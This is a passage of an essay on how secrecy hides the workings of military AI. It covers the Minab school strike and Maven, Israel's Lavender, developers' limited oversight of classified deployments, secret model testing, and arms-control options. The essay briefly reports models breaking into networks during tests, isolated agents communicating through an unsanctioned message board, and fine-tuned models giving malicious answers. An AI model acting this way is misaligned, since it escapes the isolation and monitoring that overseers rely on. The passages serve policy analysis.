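Reporters have partly corroborated the account of staff cuts without access to the review. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a programme to reduce civilian harm, which included mapping where civilians were before an attack. Allam reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026) that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. Zhang reports in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (2026) that Central Command's own team for this work shrank from ten people to one. Outsiders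 can count the lost posts, but they cannot tell whether the nine missing staff would have checked this particular target.

Secrecy does not seem to have hidden the school from the people who chose the target, since the school had a public website and appeared in Iranian business listings. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reported that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note and the military's systems did not communicate with each other. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), CNN's sources described repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. Commanders had reportedly bypassed these warnings for "expediency". If these accounts are right, Minab resembles the Patriot accidents, in which people knew of a hazard and nobody with enough authority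 fixed it.

Secrecy may have done more harm after the strike. CNN's sources said that Central Command had "locked down" what investigators learned from interviews, restricting it to a few officers, although commanders still choosing targets in Iran could have used it. One source had never seen classification used on such basic planning details, which the services had previously shared to coordinate their operations. A critic of secrecy has to identify people like these commanders, who had clearances and were in a position to act. The evidence that anyone shut them out still comes from anonymous sources, and no one has shown that a later strike went wrong for lack of the information.

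The military also put off its usual method of learning from a strike. An assessment of bomb damage normally has three phases. Central Command completed the first two within a week. They establish basic facts, such as whether the weapon hit its intended target. By early July nobody had ordered the third, in which analysts, generally from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the available intelligence. One source told CNN that this phase could not run alongside the independent investigation. Another said that the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when one of the agency's assessments contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The agency's director lost his job afterward. The order on classification forbids officials to classify information to prevent embarrassment, but it does not require them to commission an analysis in the first place.

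There are good reasons for some of the delay. An official told CNN that the mistakes went back years and had several layers, so investigators needed more time. The war also continues, and details of how American planners build target lists could help Iran. If Iran knew which buildings the American records wrongly listed as civilian, it could move weapons into them. But the senators had asked for an unclassified version, which could leave out such details and still state whether old intelligence, hurried review or software had caused the mistake.

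### What part did AI play?

Two accounts of AI's role appear to conflict. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed human analysts. They said the base was probably on a target list that Central Command had built up over decades, and that analysts had either overlooked the new wall and the school's separate entrance or failed to update the database. Albergotti thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a simple internet search could have found the school. At about the same time, officials told The New York Times (2026) that investigators were examining whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame.

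The September report partly blamed reliance on Maven, but both accounts could be true. People may have entered the wrong information years ago, and Maven may then have carried it into a strike plan that looked complete and current. Maven lets staff do in minutes what used to take hours, and it can suggest targets and weapons. In early 2026 it used Anthropic's language model Claude to summarise documents. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI which copies existing procedures can speed up such errors.

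The Pentagon's old accuracy figures for Maven measure whether the software recognises objects. Even current figures would not explain what happened at Minab, where the software could have identified a building correctly without detecting that it had become a school.

Even the scale of Maven's contribution is unclear. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), senior officials have said that the Pentagon used Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. O'Connor reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with its help, whereas The Decoder writes that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000. Suggesting a target is a different task from helping to organise a strike on one that people chose years before. A rate of 1,000 targets a day averages one every 86 seconds, but many teams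 worked in parallel and had prepared some targets long in advance, so the average does not show how long anyone spent considering the base at Minab.

Without the review and the records behind it, outsiders cannot answer these questions:

- Did Maven suggest the base as a target or move it up the list, or did planners simply use the software to process an existing entry?
- What did Maven show the people who approved the strike? In particular, did it display the age of the intelligence or the analyst's note?
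- Did anyone ask for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images, which might have revealed the wall?
- How much time did reviewers have, and how often did they reject what Maven proposed?
- How many other targets depended on equally old intelligence, and has anyone rechecked them?

The right fix would depend on the answers. If Maven never displayed the date of its information, Palantir could add a warning. If it did and reviewers ignored it, another warning might achieve little, and commanders would need to give reviewers more time or authority. If the analyst's note was in a separate system, someone would have to connect that system to Maven. A public finding of "over-reliance on AI" would not show which of these problems had occurred.

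The question about other targets matters most for systemic risk. American and Israeli forces had struck 13,000 targets by the end of the first month. If one target record in 1,000 were dangerously out of date, 13 of those strikes would have been mistaken. At the same error rate, a slower campaign against 1,300 targets would produce one or two mistaken strikes. AI could therefore increase the number of mistakes by making more strikes possible, even if each strike were no more likely to go wrong. The true error rate is unknown and can't be estimated from one confirmed disaster. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that because the software now combines so much of the intelligence, a design flaw can easily lead to "outsized problems".

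Releasing the review might not answer some of these questions, because the military may not have kept the necessary records. In February 2024 American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. An official at Central Command told Bloomberg that month that AI had helped find targets for the strikes. When Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, asked about a man killed in one of the strikes, a spokesperson said the military could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. If that is accurate, even an investigator with every clearance could not compare strikes that used AI with those that did not.

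### Israel's systems in Gaza

The best-known reporting on Israel's use of AI in Gaza also depends on anonymous insiders. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham used interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers to describe a system called Lavender in +972 Magazine. They said Lavender rated how likely each person was to belong to an armed group, and that at one point it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Staff had checked a sample and found the system was right about 90 percent of the time. According to some of the officers, a reviewer might then spend only about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

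The Israeli military disputed this, saying that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, not a list of people to attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Marijan writes that Israel has disclosed little about how its systems work and that it maintains AI does not select targets without human involvement. That claim does not contradict the officers' main complaint, because they also said a human approved each target, but they disagreed with the military about how much that approval meant.

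In November 2023 Israel's military advertised on its website that another system, the Gospel, was helping it produce targets quickly, but it has published nothing comparable about errors.

If the officers' figures are right, a 10 percent error rate among 37,000 people would mean 3,700 were wrongly marked. Both figures come from unnamed sources, and outsiders do not know how large the sample behind the error rate was, who chose it or what counted as an error. Being marked also did not necessarily mean being attacked. The officers who agreed to talk may have been unusually critical of the system, although their accounts agreed on important points and included technical detail that the military did not address.

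A fault could also affect more than one country's forces. Five people familiar with the matter told the *Washington Post* that Israel and the United States were both using Maven in the war with Iran, according to a version of the story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If so, an investigation by either military might matter to the other, though neither has said publicly whether they share what they learn about Maven's mistakes.

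In one respect, Gaza is harder to study from outside than Minab. Satellite images showed that the building in Minab was no longer part of the base, so outsiders could identify the mistake without access to American files. In Gaza, Lavender's alleged mistakes were in identifying people as militants. Investigators can photograph a destroyed apartment and name the people who died there, but they cannot determine from the ruins whether Lavender had wrongly marked one of the dead as a militant, or whether anyone had spent more than 20 seconds checking.

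## Does secrecy also keep AI developers from seeing how their models behave?

A company that builds a language model for the military may know less about how it performs in war than the Israeli officers who described Lavender's mistakes, because those officers had worked with the system. In June 2026 Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about the strike on the school in Minab, and he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. "We don't know exactly how these models were used," he said, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026).

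He added that he thought the military had followed the company's principle that a human makes the final decision. As The Next Web pointed out, he could not know this without knowing how people had used the model. He may have inferred it from how Maven normally works, but that is a weak basis for judging a strike that went wrong.

### From the developer to the classified network

*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) says Anthropic was the first developer of the most advanced AI models to put one on American classified networks. *US Military Was Using Anthropic Models as It Bombed Iran* (Outlook Business) reports that Claude reached those networks through Palantir and Amazon Web Services.

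The fullest public account of the process comes from a lawsuit. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In response, the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk" in March 2026, and Anthropic sued. A federal judge ruled mostly in its favour in August. The undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) show how a model goes into service:

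1. Anthropic trains a version for national security users, called Claude Gov, and gives it to the Pentagon or a defence contractor.
2. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test it with prompts that resemble real tasks. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, but it responds to feedback.
3. Once the model is in use, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down, and the model does not change by itself.
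4. To provide a better version, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one, and the testing starts again.

Many more companies now supply AI for such networks. In May 2026 the War Department, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, announced agreements with eight, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. Their AI will run at Impact Level 6, which covers secret data, and Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense (2026) describes as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

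### What the developer no longer sees

The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes stop it. Claude Gov has a limited monitor that gives prompts a risk score but cannot intervene. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts, so it has no usage records to search for problems.

Anthropic depends on customers to report failures. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Anthropic heard about the problem and worked with the agency and other companies to fix it. From its government customers, however, Anthropic says it "only ever received positive feedback" about Claude's performance, apart from the dispute over permitted uses. The judge treated this as evidence that the Pentagon had trusted the product. It is less reassuring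 about safety, because defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024 and every language model makes mistakes. Either users found nothing worth reporting or their reports did not reach Anthropic.

Even a developer that hears about an error may be unable to reproduce it. Suppose a model summarises a long intelligence report and drops the words "no longer" from "no longer used as an ammunition depot". To find the cause, an engineer needs the exact version of the model, the full report and any instructions that the contractor's software added. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input may produce the error only occasionally. If the error appears once in 200 attempts, the engineer has to run the input about 600 times for a 95 percent chance of seeing it again (1 − 0.995^600 ≈ 0.95). A computer can do that quickly with the original input,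 but an engineer who has only an analyst's description of the error may never reproduce it.

Developers also cannot see some unclassified uses of their models. Some businesses pay for arrangements under which the developer keeps none of their prompts, and a company that releases a model for anyone to download may learn almost nothing about what people do with it. Anthropic can find many of Claude's general faults through civilian use, but it is more likely to miss faults that appear only in military work. This matters because, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues explain, AI performance can fall sharply when conditions differ from the training data, even in ways a person would consider irrelevant.

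The Pentagon could partly make up for this by pooling the prompts and risk scores itself. It could also compare several companies' models on the same task, which no single supplier can do. But it would still need the developer to explain a fault that came from training and to train a replacement model.

### What other suppliers have negotiated

OpenAI describes a much closer view of its models. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the Pentagon reaches them only through the cloud, and OpenAI runs its own safety software, including classifiers that sort prompts or answers to detect forbidden uses. OpenAI says this setup lets it verify independently that the military is respecting its limits. Engineers with security clearances work with the military, and cleared safety researchers are also involved.

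Outsiders can confirm only part of this. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. An amendment dated 27 February 2026 allows OpenAI's engineers to work in combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations. The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section.

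Even the basic terms of a contract can be hard to establish. One of the released documents called for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would rarely turn down a military request. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI and the Pentagon say the document was a draft and that the final agreement has no such clause.

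Google seems to have negotiated less control than OpenAI. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites reporting that Google agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, and 9to5Google reports that the company has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. These terms come from press reports because the full contract is classified, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. Before the deal, The Next Web reported, Google employees warned in a letter that the company would be unable to monitor its AI on networks isolated from the internet. The documents released so far contain no oversight section for Google or for xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, but they do not include either company's contract for classified networks. Fortune (2026) reports that xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon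 accepted similar terms on permitted use, but those terms reveal little about how much the companies can see of their models' behavior.

Cleared staff on site can recover some of the lost information. An engineer who learns of the error about the ammunition depot can rerun the real input there. She cannot share that input with colleagues who lack clearances, but she could send them an invented report that triggers the same mistake. This would work only if users told her about the error and officials agreed that the invented report revealed nothing secret.

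The original 2025 contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI offer another partial substitute by allowing the Pentagon to give the companies test data for military tasks and briefings on its missions. A developer could use these to measure how often its model fails at such tasks, but only for the kinds of failure the test writers anticipated.

### Why the military limits a supplier's view

Some of the reasons are ordinary security concerns. A record of prompts would show which places and people analysts were asking about, and a company that kept such records for several agencies would be a valuable target for spies.

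The Pentagon also fears interference from Anthropic. In the memo that justified Anthropic's designation, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Free Malaysia Today's *US govt says Anthropic AI an 'unacceptable risk' to military* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the government made the same argument. Anthropic replied that it has no "kill switch" and no view of the model once it is in use, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The judge found that the government had largely abandoned the claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

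Anthropic's lack of access was therefore an answer to the charge of sabotage, but it also prevents the company from finding faults. In principle, cleared engineers could read a record of failures without being able to change the model. OpenAI's arrangement gives the supplier more control than that, since it can update its own classifiers. A military worried about interference therefore has more reason to worry about OpenAI's arrangement than about Anthropic's.

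Toh and Mullins (2026) report in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that Michael's broader objection was to one private company setting the military's rules. This is a strong argument against giving a supplier a veto over operations and a weaker one against telling it about mistakes, but the two can be hard to separate in practice. After the American raid that captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude. Scientific American reports that the question alarmed the Pentagon, although Anthropic denied that it was meant as disapproval. Michael's memo cited what appears to be the same exchange as a reason for distrust. The judge noted that the record did not show whether the executive was worried about morality, the law or Claude's ability to do the job. If a company can lose its contracts for asking about a model's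 use, its engineers will be reluctant to ask how well the model worked.

Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes an October bill from a Republican and a Democratic senator. Companies with AI contracts worth at least $100 million would have to report security incidents, such as a theft, to the Pentagon within 72 hours, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days. The reporting duties she describes fall on the companies, so the Pentagon would learn about faults found elsewhere but would not have to tell developers about faults that military users find.

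### Government tests that outsiders cannot check

Developers and outside researchers also want to know what governments learn when they test models for dangerous abilities. The October 2024 presidential memorandum that ordered inventories of high-impact AI also assigned the Energy Department classified tests for nuclear and radiological dangers, assigned the NSA classified tests for cyber dangers, and called for a plan for classified tests for chemical and biological dangers. Separately, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

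In August 2026 the White House went further in both testing and secrecy. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government early access to models with advanced cyber abilities. The government could have up to 30 days to check whether a model can find software flaws or carry out sophisticated attacks. Officials expect to classify both the tests and the threshold that determines which models need them, according to Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests*. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House also declined to publish the framework, which only selected companies have seen.

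A test of dangerous knowledge often has to be secret. A good set of questions about nuclear weapons design, with an answer key, would show a bomb-maker which steps matter. Published questions can also end up in a model's training data, and a high score may then reflect memory more than ability. But neither reason applies to the programme's rules. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the test but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works", according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP*.

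Keeping test methods secret also makes errors harder to catch. Testers can badly underestimate a model's abilities if they give it too few attempts or poor tools. An outside specialist might notice this by reading the procedure, but couldn't if told only that the model "passed".

Publishing a test lets outsiders judge its results and repeat it. In a published test from 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes, both government bodies, examined OpenAI's o1 model before its release. The American institute gave it 40 publicly available hacking challenges. The model solved 45 percent, while the best of the older models tested solved 35 percent. Readers can work out that this is 18 challenges against 14, a gap small enough to be luck, and researchers could run the same challenges on other models. Models were far weaker then than they are today, so publishing such a result was less risky.

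Officials can also give developers useful information from secret tests without making the tests public. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing Claude for nuclear risks in 2024. It later gave Anthropic a list of warning signs for use outside classified facilities. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier and reported in 2025 that the classifier caught about 95 percent of dangerous nuclear questions in a test on artificial examples and wrongly flagged no harmless ones. Other developers could copy this approach, but the public still could not check whether the warning signs were well chosen.

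### Should a state build the most advanced AI in secret?

The most ambitious proposal would make the development of the models themselves secret. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for tight security in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI that could do the work of an AI researcher by about 2027, and thought its successors would give whoever controlled them a decisive military advantage. A spy could steal such AI by copying the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, or by learning the methods behind it, which one employee could explain in a conversation.

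Aschenbrenner argued that private companies could not withstand a determined effort by the Chinese state. He predicted that the American government would take charge by 2027 or 2028, with the core researchers working in a secure facility. His argument is partly about safety. A country with a lead of a year or two would have time to pause over a dangerous model, but with a lead of a month or two it would be under pressure to continue.

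His premise about theft has good support. In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, identified 38 ways to steal a developer's model weights. They concluded that no developer could yet reliably stop the most capable state attackers.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who also left OpenAI in 2024, made the opposing case in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches the best people at every kind of mental work. Kokotajlo argued that nobody yet knows how to make sure such a system has the goals its builders intend, and that the evidence about its goals will probably be ambiguous. In a secret project, he argued, a small group under pressure to win a race would have to interpret that evidence, while most of the world's specialists would not know there was anything to examine. He also argued that secrecy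 would let a few people gain enormous power before anyone else could object.

Research on existing models gives some support to his point about specialists. In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues, most of them outside the major AI companies, reported that they had trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave malicious answers to about a fifth of a set of questions unrelated to code, including advice that could injure people. Researchers they had surveyed beforehand did not expect this result. OpenAI later investigated the cause inside its own models. The outside researchers never had GPT-4o's weights. They used a service OpenAI sold that let customers train the model further on OpenAI's computers.

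The experiment also suggests that Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo disagree less than their titles imply, because structured access of this kind lets outsiders study a model while its developer protects the weights. In October 2024 Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball asked companies to disclose dangerous new abilities, the goals they train models to follow and their reasons for thinking a model is safe, none of which requires releasing weights. Training methods are harder to separate from safety information, since a full explanation of why a model misbehaves may reveal how its developer built it. When in doubt, a state programme would probably keep such information secret.

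Later writers have questioned whether a single secret programme would be secure. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argued in December 2024 that merging Western projects would concentrate power dangerously, and they were unsure it would improve security, since a national project could provoke more determined spying. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that rivals would detect a crash programme and might sabotage it before it succeeded. If they are right, enemies would know the programme existed even though secrecy kept friendly scientists from seeing its faults. The three still wanted strong protection for model weights, to keep them from terrorists.

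Private companies can also develop AI out of public view, and they partly choose what to disclose. According to The Intercept, OpenAI and Anthropic revealed in 2026 that models had broken into other companies' networks during testing. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the OpenAI case and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. Investigators with security clearance in a state programme might have discovered the same thing, but other developers running large groups of agents would not have known to check theirs.

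## Can rival states share warnings without giving away capabilities?

Even a state that shared every finding about AI among its own developers would know little about how a rival's systems behave. When two militaries' automated systems react to each other, each government has only half the information it would need to predict the result.

Two booksellers produced a harmless version of this problem in 2011. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed that they were asking more than a million dollars on Amazon for a textbook about flies. One seller's software apparently set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper, while the other's software charged 1.270589 times the first seller's price. Each full round therefore raised both prices by about 27 percent, and the higher one passed $23 million. Either rule would have worked normally against a competitor with a fixed price. Eisen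 could deduce both rules because the prices were public, but a navy has far fewer chances to see how a rival's weapons respond to a threat.

### An encounter between naval drones

Suppose two rival navies, North and South, patrol the same strait with armed, uncrewed boats. North's boats move to within 2 kilometres of unidentified vessels so their cameras can get a clear picture. South's boats treat any vessel that comes within 3 kilometres and keeps approaching as a possible attacker. One night, a boat from North and a boat from South are 4 kilometres apart.

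1. North's boat starts to close the gap at 10 metres per second.
2. After 100 seconds it is 3 kilometres away. South's boat switches on its fire-control radar, which tracks a target precisely enough to aim a weapon.
3. North's software takes this as a sign that a missile may follow, and jams the radar.
4. South's software loses track of a boat that was still approaching. It classes jamming at this range as an attack and gives its operator 15 seconds to approve a missile launch.
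5. The operator sees the alert and the countdown, and approves.

The exchange takes about two minutes. Nothing has malfunctioned, and a human has made the final decision. Tests against merchant ships, or against a navy's own boats, would not have revealed the problem.

To foresee it, North would need to know:

- how near a vessel can come before South's boats treat it as a threat
- what makes them switch on fire-control radar
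- how they interpret jamming
- how long an operator has to decide, and what happens if nobody answers.

South would need to know:

- that North's boats routinely approach other vessels, and how close they come
- that they jam fire-control radar automatically
- whether a person can call them off in time.

Rivals can share some of this information without giving much away. South, for example, will soon learn how close North's boats come by watching them. But if South knew exactly what triggers the jamming, it could provoke the boats repeatedly and record their signals. If North knew about the 15-second limit, it could plan an attack that gave operators too many decisions at once.

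There is some experimental evidence that automated decisions can escalate unpredictably. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe simulations from 2024 in which language models played national leaders. All five models tested escalated at the start, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Those models are now several generations old and were playing governments, so the results are weak evidence of how often real drones would escalate.

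### How much inspection is too much?

Inspections could in principle supply the missing information. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why states seldom accept them. In its model, one state might secretly build a weapon, and the other wants to be sure that it hasn't. Inspectors must see enough to deter cheating. But if they see too much, their government learns how to win a war or an arms race against the inspected state, and may prefer to use that advantage. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security tradeoff.

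If we leave out the discount they apply to future gains, cheating does not pay when:

[λ + *τ*(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in one period, and *τ* is the chance that monitors detect an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the most the cheater can lose if the deal collapses, *G* is the gain from having the weapon, and *k* is the cost of the effort. The bracket on the left is the chance that the cheating is discovered, either because the weapon exists or because monitors found the work in progress.

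With the invented values *S* = 10, *G* = 30 and *k* = 1, monitors need at least a 38 percent chance of detection if λ is 0.2, and at least 71 percent if λ is 0.3. If the inspected state cannot safely allow inspections that give more than a 60 percent chance, a deal is possible in the first case but not in the second. In general, no acceptable level of openness exists when deterring cheating requires more openness than the inspected state can safely allow.

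Software is likely to meet that condition. Engineers can change a program in hours and copy it to a whole fleet after inspectors leave, so monitoring has to be intrusive and almost constant. The same code that shows whether a boat has a forbidden function may also show how it picks targets and how to fool it. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons, because ships are large and look different from civilian goods. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that technologies with both civilian and military uses are hardest to control when inspectors cannot easily tell the two uses apart and when the technology is deeply embedded in both the economy and the armed forces. AI has both features. States could still limit things they can see from outside, such as the number of armed boats or where they sail.

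Coe and Vaynman support the model with cases from the past century. Britain resisted inspections between the world wars partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Saddam Hussein feared that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams.

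Governments can also exaggerate how much openness would harm them. During talks on the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, Soviet political leaders concluded that their military was resisting inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect its strength. They then accepted inspections they had refused for years.

The model is about agreements to limit weapons. States may still be able to share warnings where they cannot agree on limits, because a warning about a dangerous interaction does not require anyone to prove that a weapon is absent.

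### Nuclear locks

At the height of the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union in general terms about permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone without the right code from arming a nuclear weapon, but kept the circuits and codes secret. President Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962, and his administration wanted the Soviet Union to adopt similar controls. It shared the idea through several channels, including a public speech that December by John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel. The Soviet Union later developed its own locks, but it is unclear how much the American message contributed.

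Telling the Soviets about the locks on American nuclear weapons gave away little, because a lock still works when an enemy knows about it, as long as the codes stay secret. It carried some risk, since Soviet planners learned that cutting off the people with the codes could leave some weapons unusable. But the United States had an obvious reason to share the information, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too.

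North could similarly disclose a safeguard, such as that its boats stop and turn away if they lose contact with their operators. Admitting a fault is much harder. The American government described its locks within months of ordering them, but the public didn't learn for decades how much had depended on one switch at Goldsboro.

### The incidents at sea agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often harassed each other. An American destroyer, the USS Walker, collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in May 1967. In May 1972 the two governments signed an agreement to prevent such incidents. Its main rules are simple:

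- Ships that watch the other side's vessels must stay far enough away to avoid a risk of collision.
- Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships.
- Ships use agreed signals to explain what they are doing.
- Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft.
- The navies exchange information about collisions and other incidents through their naval attachés, and meet every year to review how the agreement is working.

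The United States and the Soviet Union could check compliance with their 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement without inspections. A captain could see whether the other ship was keeping its distance, and incident reports mostly concerned events both crews had witnessed. Serious incidents became less common after 1972, although relations between the two countries were also improving then. The agreement could not stop deliberate confrontation. In February 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American warships that had entered Black Sea waters claimed by the Soviet Union.

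For the two drones, a rule of this kind would work better than exchanging software. If both navies had agreed to keep their uncrewed boats at least 4 kilometres apart, North's boat would never have started its approach, and neither side would have revealed its thresholds. However, North's cameras would get poorer pictures. The 1972 agreement gives no minimum distance in metres and relies on the captain's judgment, but programmers would need a number. The boats would also have to recognise each other reliably, perhaps by an agreed radio signal.

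### Checking a warhead without seeing its design

Physicists have found a way to get around the tradeoff for nuclear warheads. Suppose a treaty requires a state to dismantle some of them. Inspectors want to know that each one is real, but the owner doesn't want them to learn how it is built. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed the following method:

1. Inspectors pick a reference warhead that they have reason to believe is real, for instance one chosen at random from a deployed missile.
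2. The owner secretly calculates how many neutrons from a beam would pass through that warhead to each of many detectors. It then preloads each detector with whatever is missing from an agreed total, say 1,000. If 300 neutrons would get through at one point, that detector starts at 700.
3. The owner prepares two identical sets of detectors. The inspectors decide at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the one they are checking.
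4. Neutrons pass through both warheads. If both are real, every detector ends at about 1,000, so the inspectors see a flat result that reveals nothing about the design.
5. A fake lets through a different number. If 450 neutrons pass where 300 should, the detector ends at 1,150.

The owner could try to preload one set to suit a fake, but the inspectors would have a 50% chance of putting that set behind the reference warhead and noticing the mismatch. An owner who cheated in five rounds would have a 1 in 32 chance of escaping detection. Researchers demonstrated the method in 2016 on small cubes of steel and aluminium, but no treaty has used it.

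Inspectors used a simpler technique under the INF Treaty. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz explain that a detector could tell the two missiles apart by measuring neutrons, because their warheads were arranged differently.

Part of this carries over to AI. A state can publish a hash of its model, a short code that is calculated from the model's file and changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors could later use the hash to check that a boat was running the same model, without reading the model themselves. But they would need trusted access to the boat's computer, and the owner could install different software after they left. Cryptographers can also prove that a hidden model gave certain answers, although producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model. In principle, North could use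 such a proof to show South that its secret software had passed 1,000 simulated encounters.

Such a proof would not show how the system would behave in encounter 1,001. The warhead test works because the inspectors have a real warhead for comparison and the laws of physics fix how many neutrons pass through it. Nobody has a reference AI model that both sides know to be safe. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent of these physical measurements for detecting harmful behaviour in advance, and that research into how neural networks work internally has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept.

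### Proposals for military AI

Most current proposals therefore avoid inspection and rely on confidence-building measures, which make states more predictable to each other without limiting their weapons. OpenAI and a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on these measures with other AI companies and policy researchers. The resulting paper, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), recommends crisis hotlines, incident sharing, joint exercises to look for faults, and sharing test methods and data. Danzig has also called for agreed reporting systems.

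Shoker and colleagues argue that states can cooperate on safety while keeping research on performance to themselves, as AI companies sometimes do. Their argument is most convincing for test methods. North could give South a list of the encounters it simulates, such as a boat losing contact while someone is jamming it, without saying how its boats performed. South might then find a fault in its own boats, though it might also infer something about what worries North's engineers.

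Incident reports are riskier, because a rival could exploit a fault until someone repairs it. The two navies could exchange reports after repairs, but the delay would leave the other side exposed to any similar fault in its own systems. Discussing encounters that both navies saw, as under the 1972 agreement, carries less risk.

A hotline might prevent a second missile, but it could not have stopped the one in the example, because nobody can reach a foreign officer, explain the problem and get an order to the boat within 15 seconds.

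Joint simulations address the problem most directly, but each side would have to reveal roughly how its systems respond. A neutral body could run the two sets of rules together and report only the dangerous combinations. Coe and Vaynman note that a third party can, in principle, remove the tradeoff in arms inspections if both sides trust it to be impartial and to keep out spies. Few governments would trust a third party that far after the CIA used the inspectors in Iraq for spying.

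Rival states could start more modestly by agreeing on terms. In *AI and International Security*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas argues that managing these risks requires a shared vocabulary. If North records a "navigation error" and South a "hostile approach", they may not realise they are describing the same event.

Political support for agreements on military AI is weak. More than 60 countries, including the United States, backed a non-binding plan for responsible military AI at a 2024 summit in Seoul. At the next summit, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the agreement, according to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian research institute CIGI.

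### The Geneva decision of November 2026

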